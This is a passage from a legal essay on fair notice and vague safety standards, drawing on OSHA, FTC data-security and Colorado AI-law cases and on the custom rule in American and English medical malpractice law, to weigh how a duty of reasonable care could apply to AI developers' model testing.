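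If this requirement applied to AI, a regulator that accused a developer of testing too little would have to name the missing evaluation and show that the developer could have run it and would probably have learned something from it. That would make the hearing fairer, but the developer would still find out only after the release that the evaluation was expected.

### A company's own records

The custom rule now covers very little. The Fifth Circuit's *Echo Powerline, L.L.C. v. OSHRC* (2020) concerned a crew rehanging power lines in Oklahoma after an ice storm. One of the lines whipped up into a live line, killing a worker and badly burning another. The regulation required "the tension-stringing method, barriers, or other equivalent measures" to minimise the chance of such contact. The company had parked a truck with its arm extended as a barrier, and experienced linemen testified that this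 was normal practice.

The court considered the evidence of custom irrelevant. It distinguished performance standards, which set a goal and let the employer choose how to reach it, from specification standards, which prescribe methods. Custom mattered only for very general performance standards, and in more than forty years the court had never applied that rule beyond the protective-equipment provisions. The power-line regulation identified a specific danger and ways to prevent it, so it gave employers enough notice by itself, even though it allowed "equivalent" measures. A drafter could copy this structure for AI by naming a danger and some accepted tests for it, and allowing any other test that detects the danger as reliably.

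Echo's own safety rules also required a barrier, in terms close to the regulation's, and the court held that the actual knowledge shown by those rules would have cured any vagueness. An employer can therefore have notice from its internal documents even if the law's wording doesn't provide it.

In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit relied more heavily on such documents. In 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau from a platform during a show and drowned her. OSHA had no rule about killer whales, so it used the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA must also show that a feasible precaution would have removed or substantially reduced the hazard. SeaWorld's final penalty was $7,000.

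SeaWorld argued that it lacked fair notice that it would have to keep trainers behind barriers or at a distance. The court disagreed, mainly because of what SeaWorld already knew. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991. SeaWorld banned swimming with him and let only experienced trainers work near him. Its incident reports described whales that bit trainers or pulled them into the water, sometimes without warning. It had also suspended some kinds of contact after earlier accidents, so it could have anticipated that OSHA would require similar measures.

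Following industry custom did not help SeaWorld. After an earlier attack at its San Diego park, California's safety inspectors noted that it followed industry standards and was a recognised leader in training killer whales, but warned that its procedures had not fully worked. An industry leader can follow the best available practice and still have notice, from its own accidents, that the practice is inadequate. SeaWorld's case is probably the closest parallel to that of a frontier developer, which has test logs and incident reports of dangers that nobody else has seen.

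*SeaWorld* is hard to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's refusal to hold S&H's precautions against it. The best explanation is the difference in accident records. S&H's witnesses knew of only one fall from the outside of a building in their trade, and S&H had removed its cause, a metal loop on which a worker had tripped. SeaWorld had several deaths and many lesser incidents to learn from. An AI company that adds a test out of caution should be in S&H's position, while one that keeps using a safeguard after it has repeatedly failed looks more like SeaWorld. Unfortunately, a company can stay in S&H's position by keeping poor records.

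The general duty clause also covers only preventable hazards. In an earlier case that the D.C. Circuit discussed, OSHA had defined the hazard at a chemical plant as the "possibility" that a gas would accumulate. The Review Commission rejected this definition because nobody could eliminate the possibility without closing the plant. A regulator that defined an AI hazard as the possibility of misuse would have the same difficulty. It would do better to identify a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and a safeguard that would have blocked it.

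### Three break-ins at Wyndham

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces a general duty, a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". When Congress gave the agency power over unfair competition in 1914, a Senate committee considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it because businesses could always come up with new ones. In 2005 the agency began using the ban on unfair practices against companies that failed to protect customers' data from hackers. Almost all of them settled, but the hotel company Wyndham fought its case, which led to the Third Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

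Hackers broke into Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. In April 2008 they guessed their way into an administrator's account, found unencrypted information for more than 500,000 customer accounts and sent it to a Russian internet domain. In March 2009 they took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham did not notice for two months, although the hackers used malware from the first attack. Late that year they took the details of another 69,000 customers from 28 hotels, and Wyndham found out only when a card company received complaints. The FTC put the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more.

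According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and failed to put firewalls between their systems, the corporate network and the internet. It knowingly connected at least one hotel whose operating system had not received a security update in over three years. On at least one system made by Micros, the username and password were both "micros". The court took these allegations as true because, at this early stage, it was deciding only whether the FTC could sue over them.

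Since 1994 a practice has counted as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the Hand formula, since it weighs the savings from weak security against the losses from theft. Wyndham (2014) argued in its reply brief that a command to "act reasonably" did not give fair notice, and that the FTC's settlements with other companies could not provide that notice either. The company demanded that the FTC first state, with "ascertainable certainty", which security practices the law required.

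The phrase "ascertainable certainty" goes back to a 1976 Fifth Circuit case about roofers, but its best-known use is in *General Electric Co. v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1995. General Electric was disposing of old transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. It rinsed them with a solvent, then distilled the dirty solvent to reuse part of it. The Environmental Protection Agency read its regulations as forbidding the distilling and fined the company $25,000. The court found that reading permissible but cancelled the fine, because a company that studied the regulations and the agency's public statements in good faith could not have identified the agency's reading with ascertainable certainty. The agency's own officials had disagreed about it.

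The Third Circuit refused to apply this test to Wyndham because, unlike the court in General Electric's case, it was not deferring to an agency's interpretation of the law. When a judge defers to an agency on an unclear text, a company can predict the outcome only if it knows what the agency thinks. But the FTC had issued no rule, decision or document on data security to which the court would defer, as Wyndham itself insisted, so the judges would interpret the statute themselves, as in any civil case. According to the National Law Review, Wyndham was therefore entitled to notice only of the general standard for unfair practices, not of the specific security measures the FTC wanted.

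That standard did not have to be very exact. JD Supra's *Third Circuit Not Hospitable to Wyndham* quotes the court's remark that the notice test is "especially lax for civil statutes that regulate economic activities", which follows *Hoffman Estates*. Wyndham had enough notice because it could reasonably foresee that a court might apply the statute to its conduct. Companies could tell from the three-part definition to expect a comparison of costs and benefits, and due process did not entitle them to a law that left no close cases.

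The court did not think this was a close call. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points and no encryption for certain files, which is a simpler charge than that its firewalls or encryption were too weak. After the second break-in, at the latest, the company should have realised that a court could find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook for businesses in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices, and its complaints against other companies described similar failings. The court agreed with Wyndham that settlements in which companies admitted nothing were of little use as guidance, but it thought the complaints were helpful. Wyndham and the FTC settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether the company's security had been unfair.

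After *Wyndham*, AI developers are unlikely to defeat a civil case merely because no regulator has published a list of required tests. But the reasoning is easier to accept for hotels, because banks and card companies have long experience of what stolen card numbers cost, and a basic firewall was cheap and familiar. AI developers have no similar record to draw on, so a comparison of costs and benefits gives them less warning of what the law requires.

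Since then, the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes (*Loper Bright*, 2024). Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, a defendant is therefore less likely to succeed in demanding ascertainable certainty when an agency enforces a statute directly. That demand could still matter if an agency wrote regulations about AI testing and then interpreted them in an unexpected way.

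### Suing on a duty and ordering a company to obey it

Three years after *Wyndham*, the FTC lost a case against LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, over a very similar duty. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC had found the laboratory's data security poor enough to be an unfair practice, and had ordered it to set up and maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

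In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the FTC's order because it objected to the remedy. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice, as Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific* points out. But they complained that the order demanded a complete overhaul and "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order*, 2018).

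The court reached this conclusion by imagining how a judge would enforce the order. Suppose the FTC later accuses LabMD of violating the order because its security programme lacks a safeguard that the order doesn't mention. The FTC's expert testifies that no reasonable programme would omit it, and LabMD's expert testifies that many do. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* explains that the judge would have no standard for choosing between them. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding a term to the order and punishing LabMD for breaking it. Over time, the court would end up managing the company's computer security.

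A duty can be clear enough to sue on but too unclear to repeat in an order. Differences in the judge's task and in the consequences for the company help explain why. In the original suit, the FTC describes what a company did over a fixed period and lists the safeguards it lacked. The judge weighs that record for the first time, and the usual result is an order about future conduct, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. The order may last for 20 years, and a company that disobeys it risks contempt of court or penalties that increase every day. The order should therefore specify what the company has to do.

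The law of contempt requires more precision than the law of liability. Midpage's *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) lists the authorities in the case. One holds that penalties for disobeying a vague command violate due process, and another requires clear and convincing evidence of contempt. An expert's opinion about what is reasonable will seldom be clear and convincing evidence that a company broke an order that never mentioned the matter.

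The decision has critics. Inside Privacy notes that the court did not discuss "fencing-in", the long-standing doctrine that lets the FTC write orders broader than the violation it has proved, so that the company cannot resume the practice in a slightly different form. A very specific order can become obsolete, and a company can obey it without fixing related problems. If the FTC had ordered LabMD only to remove file-sharing software, the laboratory could have complied and left its passwords unprotected. The agency's later data-security orders are a sensible compromise, combining the general duty with specific safeguards such as encryption and limits on who can see which files.

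The same compromise is available for AI. A court that found a developer's testing unreasonable could order the developer to test each new model for specific abilities, with outside experts, before release. An order just to "maintain a reasonable evaluation programme" would probably fail in the Eleventh Circuit.

A statute that fined developers directly for unreasonable testing is a harder case. It would penalize a breach of the general duty without a prior order, so a developer could argue that the concern in *LabMD* about punishing people for breaking vague commands applied from the start. A court that followed *Wyndham* would probably reject that argument unless the fine was ruinous. Legislators could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring a specific order after the first finding of carelessness and reserving heavy penalties for disobeying it.

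### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado gave courts a chance to apply these principles to AI. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, as the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Coverage therefore depended on how people used a system, not how capable it was, but a frontier model could be covered.

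The Act presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if the developer met the Act's fairly concrete documentation and disclosure requirements. This gave developers some protection, although the attorney general could rebut the presumption.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the state's AI Act before it took effect on 30 June. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) lists the grounds as free speech, interference with interstate commerce, equal protection and due process. The vagueness claim falls under due process. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI alleged that the law did not adequately define key terms, such as "historical discrimination", "algorithmic discrimination" and the high-risk systems it covered. xAI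 added that the vagueness invited arbitrary enforcement, since only the attorney general could enforce the law.

xAI was challenging a law built around a duty of "reasonable care", but that phrase is not among the examples that Mealey's quotes. Leaving it unchallenged was probably the better strategy, because the reasoning of *Wyndham* would have weighed against an attack on such a settled phrase. But a duty to take reasonable care to avoid something is only as clear as the thing to be avoided. A developer can choose sensible precautions against discrimination only if it knows what counts as discrimination, and the Act exempted some differential treatment intended to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. A duty to take reasonable care against "catastrophic risk" would be open to the same attack if the statute left that term undefined.

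The free-speech claim could also have strengthened the vagueness claim. xAI argued that the law would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views. If a court had agreed that this burdened speech, Colorado could not have relied on the lenient vagueness review that courts give economic laws.

About two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department intervened on its side. The National Law Review calls this the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. xAI, the department and Weiser then jointly asked the court to suspend the case because the state's legislators might replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that his order barred the state from investigating or penalising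 any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. HR Dive (2026) reports that once Colorado adopted rules or a new law, xAI would have 28 days to seek that injunction or amend its complaint.

Colorado had agreed to pause enforcement of its law, and the judge did not have to decide whether any part of it was unconstitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* accurately describes the order as blocking the state from enforcing the law, but that description could suggest that xAI had won a legal argument.

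The legislature quickly repealed and replaced the earlier Act, before its duty of reasonable care had taken effect. The governor signed the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and it requires the attorney general to write rules, which the earlier Act had only allowed. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on proposed rules on 26 October. In early October xAI's suit was still pending, enforcement remained suspended, and no court had ruled on the vagueness claim. If the final rules explain the new law's open terms in advance, Colorado will have done what the Fifth Circuit told OSHA to do in 1978, and xAI will find it harder to argue that developers must guess.

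## How medical custom came to define negligence, and how far it still does

A defendant in an ordinary negligence suit can do what everyone else in its trade does and still lose. The Fifth Circuit accepted this even while it let building contractors rely on custom against OSHA. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the captains' own radio sets aboard the tugs did not work. One captain said he would have put into port if he had heard the forecast.

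Towing companies did not generally supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the tugs liable for lacking them. Hand agreed that common practice is usually prudent, but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the last word (quoted in Gibson 2008, *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*). He did not need to go that far to decide the case, because he also found that there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and some did not. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how a court should treat a defendant who followed a truly universal practice.

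Medicine became the main exception. *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters, 2002) quotes a leading treatise, which says doctors have the privilege of setting their own legal standards "merely by adopting their own practices". Under this rule, a doctor wins the case by proving that other doctors customarily do the same thing, and the jury does not consider whether the practice is sensible. A standard based on custom seems much easier to know in advance than reasonable care, which is part of its appeal for other technical fields. Choi has explored extending the idea to AI developers.

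### From ordinary skill to customary practice

Nineteenth-century courts required ordinary skill and care of doctors, much as they did of anyone else. In an early Illinois case, a doctor named Ritchey was negligent for not returning the next day to examine his patient. Such cases were rare at first. Illinois Court History counts two malpractice decisions by state appellate courts between 1790 and 1830, 21 in the next 30 years, and 117 between 1860 and 1890.

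One of the 117 was *Small v. Howard* (1880), in which a doctor in a Massachusetts country town of about 2,500 people had treated a badly cut wrist. The state's highest court required only the skill of ordinary doctors in similar places, because a country doctor had little chance to gain the experience of an eminent city surgeon. This became known as the locality rule, and it tied the standard to a doctor's peers, although the court was concerned more with their level of skill than with the procedures they used.

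New York's highest court came closer to a custom rule in *Pike v. Honsinger* (1898), a suit over the treatment of a broken kneecap. The court said a doctor must have the learning and skill that local doctors ordinarily possess, use reasonable care and his best judgement in applying them, and keep up with the times. It added that a doctor who departs from "approved methods in general use" is liable if the patient suffers for it. Only this last duty concerns custom, and it doesn't make following custom a complete defence.

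Later courts merged these duties into one formula. *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* (Pearson, 1976) described as nearly universal a rule requiring the skill and care "commonly had and exercised by reputable, average physicians". The skill requirement concerns whether the defendant was qualified. Because the rule also defines the required care as what doctors commonly exercise, it makes their usual conduct the legal standard, even if that conduct is careless.

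Silver, in *One Hundred Years of Harmful Error* (1992), argues that malpractice law split from ordinary negligence by accident and that the distinction has no rational basis. In his account, a few episodes of "linguistic laziness" around the turn of the twentieth century persuaded later judges that the two fields had different foundations. Peters, in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024), puts more weight on doctors' rising social status, which also brought them protection from price-fixing law and corporate competitors. The two explanations are compatible, since careless wording could have created the rule and respect for doctors would explain why nobody hurried to correct it.

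The locality rule declined first. In *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968), an anaesthetist in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had given a woman in childbirth eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic, and she was left with a weak, numb leg. That dose was customary in New Bedford, but doctors in Boston, some fifty miles away, gave five milligrams or less. The court overruled *Small v. Howard* and ordered a new trial under a standard that took account of advances in the profession. Other states also widened the comparison, some to the whole country, though *The Elusive Standard of Care* notes that the locality rule survives in some places. The change was fairer to patients, but it made custom harder to discover, because a doctor in New Bedford could ask the other local anaesthetists what they did but could not ask every anaesthetist in the country.

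### Why courts trusted doctors

Judges most often justified the medical rule on the ground that jurors could more easily decide whether a doctor had followed standard practice than whether the practice was reasonable. Missouri's Supreme Court said in 1937 that jurors should not be "turned loose" to condemn a method that the most skilful surgeons uniformly used. Peters finds this concern about jurors exaggerated, because studies repeatedly show that judges and juries reach very similar conclusions about liability. That comparison is only indirect evidence, since a judge may understand medicine no better than a juror does. No study had compared verdicts under a custom rule with verdicts under a reasonableness rule.

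The other main reason was trust in the profession. States license doctors, require long training and can revoke a licence, and medical ethics tells doctors to put the patient first. Pearson therefore saw no need for courts to make doctors give enough weight to patients' safety. Arizona's Supreme Court contrasted doctors with automotive engineers in *Rossell v. Volkswagen* (1985), a suit over a car battery that leaked acid onto a baby after a crash. The court said that doctors could set their own standard of care and engineers could not, because doctors set theirs mainly to protect the public and not to increase profits.

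Another argument for deferring to custom, which Gibson takes from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, is economic. When people deal with each other voluntarily and repeatedly, custom tends to reflect the interests of both sides, and a judge who overrides it knows less than they do and has less incentive to be right. The argument assumes that the people at risk have some say in the bargain. Patients have some say because they can choose a doctor and leave, though few can judge whether a test was worth having.

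Critics of the rule answer with evidence about how doctors behave. Peters cites studies in which doctors who owned an X-ray facility ordered X-rays far more often than those who didn't, and cardiologists who performed invasive procedures recommended them far more often than those who didn't. Surgeons were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they obstructed trials of it for decades, and thousands of women had a disfiguring operation for no benefit. Satz and Vertinsky (2025), in *Customary Corruption*, add that drug companies influence doctors' education, the scientific studies they read and the regulations they work under. A company that persuades enough doctors to prescribe its drug for a new purpose changes the legal standard a court would apply to them.

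### Helling and the retreat from custom

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held ophthalmologists negligent as a matter of law even though they had followed their profession's custom. They had been seeing Barbara Helling for years about her contact lenses but did not measure the pressure in her eyes until she was 32, when they found glaucoma. By then she had permanently lost most of her field of vision. Ophthalmologists did not routinely give the pressure test to patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless, so the doctors should have given it sooner. *The Standard of Care* recounts that the court relied on *The T.J. Hooper* and on Justice Holmes's remark in a 1903 case that what is usually done is only evidence of what ought to be done.

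Gibson considers the profession's practice perfectly reasonable and the court's decision wasteful. The answer is less certain under the Hand formula. If the test cost $5 and found one case in every 25,000 patients, each case found would cost $125,000, and many people would value their sight at more than that. But this assumes that the test never misses the disease, gives no false positives, and leads to a treatment that works. Gibson cites doubts about whether the test was cost-effective even for older patients. The court made none of these calculations. It treated the low price of a single test as decisive and ignored how many tests it was requiring.

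The court also seems to have been wrong about the custom. Both sides' experts agreed that doctors did not routinely test younger patients, but a later survey, which Gibson cites, indicated that a high percentage of ophthalmologists had already been doing so. If the survey is right, the most famous decision to override a medical custom may have overridden one that did not exist, and the defendants might have lost under the custom rule as well.

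Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute requiring a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. An earlier draft had said "practiced". The change matters because doctors may possess the learning to do better than they usually practise. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's Supreme Court relied on the change to hold that the statute had not overturned *Helling*.

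The blood-bank cases of the 1980s and early 1990s may be more instructive, because they concerned a new danger. In 1983 hospitals were giving patients blood infected with the virus that causes AIDS, which no test could yet detect directly. Patients argued that blood banks should instead have tested for signs of past hepatitis, which was common among the donors most at risk of AIDS. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), Colorado's Supreme Court held that following the profession's practice created a presumption of due care, which a patient could rebut with expert evidence that the practice itself was unreasonable. The same year, in *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, a California appeals court held that a family could not recover for a blood bank's failure to use a test that other blood banks also didn't use, because "professional prudence is defined by actual or accepted practice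 within a profession". California's rule told blood banks more clearly in advance what the law required, but it gave none of them a legal reason to be the first to test.

By 2000, according to Peters, eleven states and the District of Columbia had expressly refused to treat medical custom as conclusive. Another nine states had adopted a "reasonable physician" test without saying what role custom should play. Together these made up 21 of 51 jurisdictions, or about 40%, and the law in seven more was too confused to classify. Judges in states that had abandoned the custom rule said that a profession should not be able to excuse carelessness by showing that it was widespread. They did not explain why they no longer accepted the older arguments. Peters links the change to a broader loss of medical privileges in these years, when doctors also lost their exemption from antitrust law and courts began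 requiring them to obtain informed consent.

### The 2024 Restatement and the surviving rule

In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines the standard of care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers", taking their circumstances into account. These include the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge and the resources available where the doctor works (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). A comment in the Restatement calls *Helling* "anomalous", so the Institute did not mean to give juries the freedom that Washington's court had claimed in that case.

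If 80% of doctors skip a safety check that nearly all of them would agree a competent doctor performs, a doctor who skips it is not negligent under the custom rule but is negligent under section 5. If nearly all doctors instead think skipping the check is competent, section 5 favors the doctor, though a court following *Helling* could still hold the doctor liable. Under section 5, doctors must therefore predict what their peers would approve of, and juries learn this from expert witnesses. *Regarded as Competent*, a November 2026 paper, notes that the Institute's reporters, who drafted the text, saw the reference to medical knowledge as a safeguard against bad custom. The paper asks how far that knowledge constrains what peers may call competent.

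A Restatement isn't binding, and the custom rule has outlasted many predictions of its end. Satz and Vertinsky hand-coded cases and statutes and found that custom still plays a critical role in establishing doctors' liability in most states, and in many cases a determinative one. Peters, who advised the Restatement's drafters, says that nearly half the states have abandoned the custom rule as a matter of law and that many others ignore it in practice. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a state can reject custom as conclusive even though proof of custom still usually decides cases in its courts.

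Wisconsin shows how hard it is to count the states that have rejected custom. In 2000, Peters listed it among the states that had expressly done so, based on a 1996 decision. But in 2017 its Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the standard of care is what doctors customarily provide, and that the care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". New Jersey's model jury instruction still refers to the knowledge and skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician". *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) sensibly advises doctors that, for now, many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

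### The English version

English judges came to defer to doctors even where the profession had no single custom. John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression in 1954, without a muscle relaxant or restraints, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art". The jury found for the hospital.

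Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited the *Bolam* test. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether leaving him without one would have been proper. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis, although he expected this to happen rarely. The expert opinion supporting the doctor did withstand it, and the family lost. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped applying *Bolam* to the disclosure of risks, holding that doctors must tell patients about the risks a reasonable patient would want to know, whatever other doctors usually disclose.

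For a doctor planning treatment, *Bolam* is in one respect easier to satisfy than the American custom rule, because the doctor only has to find some responsible colleagues who would do the same, without knowing what most doctors do. After *Bolitho*, the doctor also needs a reason that a judge could follow. The doctor can check both before acting, which may be why the English test has lasted so well. But a patient may have no claim even when most doctors would have given better treatment.

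### Whether doctors could know the custom

The American rule assumes that an expert witness can report what doctors customarily do. Hartz, Lucas and Cramm (2002) tested this assumption in *Physician surveys to assess customary care in medical malpractice cases* by surveying seven groups of randomly selected doctors. Each group received a summary of a primary-care malpractice case and key quotations from the experts on each side. The doctors then said whether they would have referred the patient to a specialist.

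In three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary-care doctors who replied would have made a different referral decision from the defendant's. In every case, at least 65% disagreed with one of the expert witnesses. This is partly inevitable, since opposing experts can't both be right about what is customary, but a jury that believed the wrong one would have badly misjudged ordinary practice. Most doctors, including those whose own decisions were unusual, assumed that other doctors would do the same as them. A doctor who sincerely tries to follow custom may therefore be following only a personal habit, which bears directly on whether custom gives doctors notice of what the law requires.

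The first of the three cases raises a different difficulty. If 47% of doctors would have done otherwise and 53% would have done the same, even perfect knowledge of the profession is not enough to identify a custom, because the law has never defined what share of doctors makes a practice customary.

Doctors agreed more closely on a clearer case. In *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases of Malpractice* (2005), Graber, Hartz and colleagues gave doctors a summary of the record of a hospital patient with abdominal pain, who was found at autopsy to have had a perforated ulcer. All 16 academic doctors they approached replied, and all judged the care to be below standard. Of the 20 community doctors approached, 18 replied and 16 judged it below standard. The survey covered only one case, and it asked for doctors' opinions of the care, which is closer to the test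 in section 5 than to a report of custom. But it suggests that professionals can agree on serious failures even when they disagree about borderline decisions, and that they will criticise a colleague.

Surveys like these measure what doctors say on paper, with time to think, which may differ from what they do in a busy clinic. Still, they are better evidence than one paid witness's impression. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, a trade-press report, quotes Hartz as hoping that parties would use them in court or to settle claims. A survey done after the injury could make a verdict more accurate, but it would come too late to help the defendant decide what care to give.

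Doctors seem to prefer the rule anyway. *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002) describes a focus group of 13 doctors and seven lawyers with courtroom experience, in which the doctors favoured a standard based on custom over one based on reasonableness. The sample was small, but the preference is understandable, since doctors may find it hard to know what their colleagues do and even harder to predict what a jury will think reasonable.

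### Minority practices and written guidelines

When doctors' practices differed, courts applied the "respectable minority" rule, also known as the "two schools of thought" doctrine. It protects a doctor who chose one of several recognised treatments, even if most doctors would have chosen another. A new study by Mushinski and Zahran, summarised in Healthcare Economist (2026), includes this rule in its definition of customary care, which covers the practice of physicians in good standing "or a significant minority of such physicians".

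It is hard to decide how many doctors make a minority respectable. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a surgeon had used a tourniquet to keep blood out of the operating area, and the patient suffered nerve damage. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required support from a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals but declined to say what number was considerable. Some states reject the doctrine entirely. Peters explains that where it applies, judges usually let the jury decide whether the defendant's school of thought was respectable, so the jury still ends up judging reasonableness. Gibson thinks the doctrine adds little in practice beyond an extra jury instruction.

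Clinical practice guidelines are written recommendations, usually from a medical society or government body, about how to treat a condition. They seem a better source of notice because a doctor can read them before treating anyone. But they state what doctors should do, and Peters cites research finding that nearly half of doctors don't follow them. Practice can be slow to change even where the evidence is strong. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Under a strict custom rule, a court should exclude guidelines as irrelevant unless doctors follow them, but most courts admit them without asking whether doctors do.

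Under Section 6 of the new Restatement, a doctor who followed an authoritative body's guideline can offer that as enough evidence for a jury to find no breach, though the jury may still find one. A patient, however, can't use a doctor's departure from a guideline to establish a breach. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, this should ease doctors' fear of "cookbook medicine". A cautious doctor can consult a guideline beforehand and get some legal credit for following it, which custom seldom allowed. How much that credit is justified depends on the guideline's quality, and Aaron and colleagues point out that the Restatement leaves open what to do about guidelines of uneven quality.

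### How caution raises the standard

Even a doctor who knows the custom may not be able to rely on it for long. Gibson imagines a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node and is almost sure that it is infected and that antibiotics will cure it. But there is a small chance of cancer, and the doctor worries about a lawsuit, so she orders an ultrasound she thinks is unnecessary. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes customary. A doctor who omits it then falls below the standard, and one who wants a safety margin must order a biopsy too.

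Gibson compares this to a speed limit that officials keep resetting to the previous day's average speed. If drivers stay slightly below the limit because they fear an unreliable radar gun, the limit falls and they slow down again. The process depends on a legal standard that follows actual practice and on people consistently doing more than it requires. A vague standard encourages this extra caution because people can't be sure what it requires, and when courts defer to custom, the extra caution becomes part of the standard.

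Doctors do appear to behave this way. In a survey of six specialties that Gibson cites, more than nine in ten said they sometimes or often practised defensive medicine, meaning that, to avoid liability, they gave care they did not believe the patient needed. Doctors also overestimate their chance of being sued by a factor of about three, and the chance that a negligently injured patient will sue by a factor of thirty. Gibson's main case study is electronic fetal monitoring, the continuous recording of a baby's heartbeat during labour, which went from an extra precaution to something a doctor could be negligent for omitting.

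The evidence is stronger for the first half of the argument than for the second. Doctors asked about lawsuits may exaggerate how much lawsuits affect them, as a congressional research office warned in 1994, and it is hard to separate fear of liability from other reasons for ordering more tests, such as patients' demands or manufacturers' marketing. Some defensive care also helps patients, even if it costs too much. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can also lower the standard of care. If cutting corners is profitable and courts seldom catch it, people will do less than the law requires, and a standard based on custom will fall. Gibson thinks this is unlikely in medicine, where extra tests cost the doctor little and someone else usually pays. It would be more likely in a business where the precaution delays a product and the company bears the cost.

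Custom can also hold back improvement. A doctor who adopts a better treatment early departs from custom and takes a legal risk that colleagues avoid. University doctors have told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use methods that research had discredited than to change. These doctors had fairly clear notice of what the law required, but the required treatment was wrong.

### A rule for compensation

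Doctors rarely objected that the custom rule gave them too little warning, because nearly all of these cases were private suits for damages, where a vagueness defence had almost no chance. A doctor who misjudged the custom owed compensation, which an insurer usually paid. Courts could therefore leave the rule's hardest questions unanswered, such as what share of doctors makes a custom or how many make a respectable minority. Those questions would be harder to avoid in a criminal prosecution. The wage law in *Connally* failed because employers near one Oklahoma town did not pay a single current rate, and the Iowa surveys found doctors in one state just as divided about when to refer a patient.

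Short of prosecution, professional discipline is the closest medicine comes to a penalty for substandard care. Licensing boards can suspend or expel doctors for "unprofessional conduct", and courts have generally rejected the argument that such phrases are too vague, because members of a profession know what it condemns. That reasoning is convincing when a doctor operates while drunk, but much less so when 47% of the profession would have made the opposite decision.

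## Whether AI developers' custom could set their standard of care

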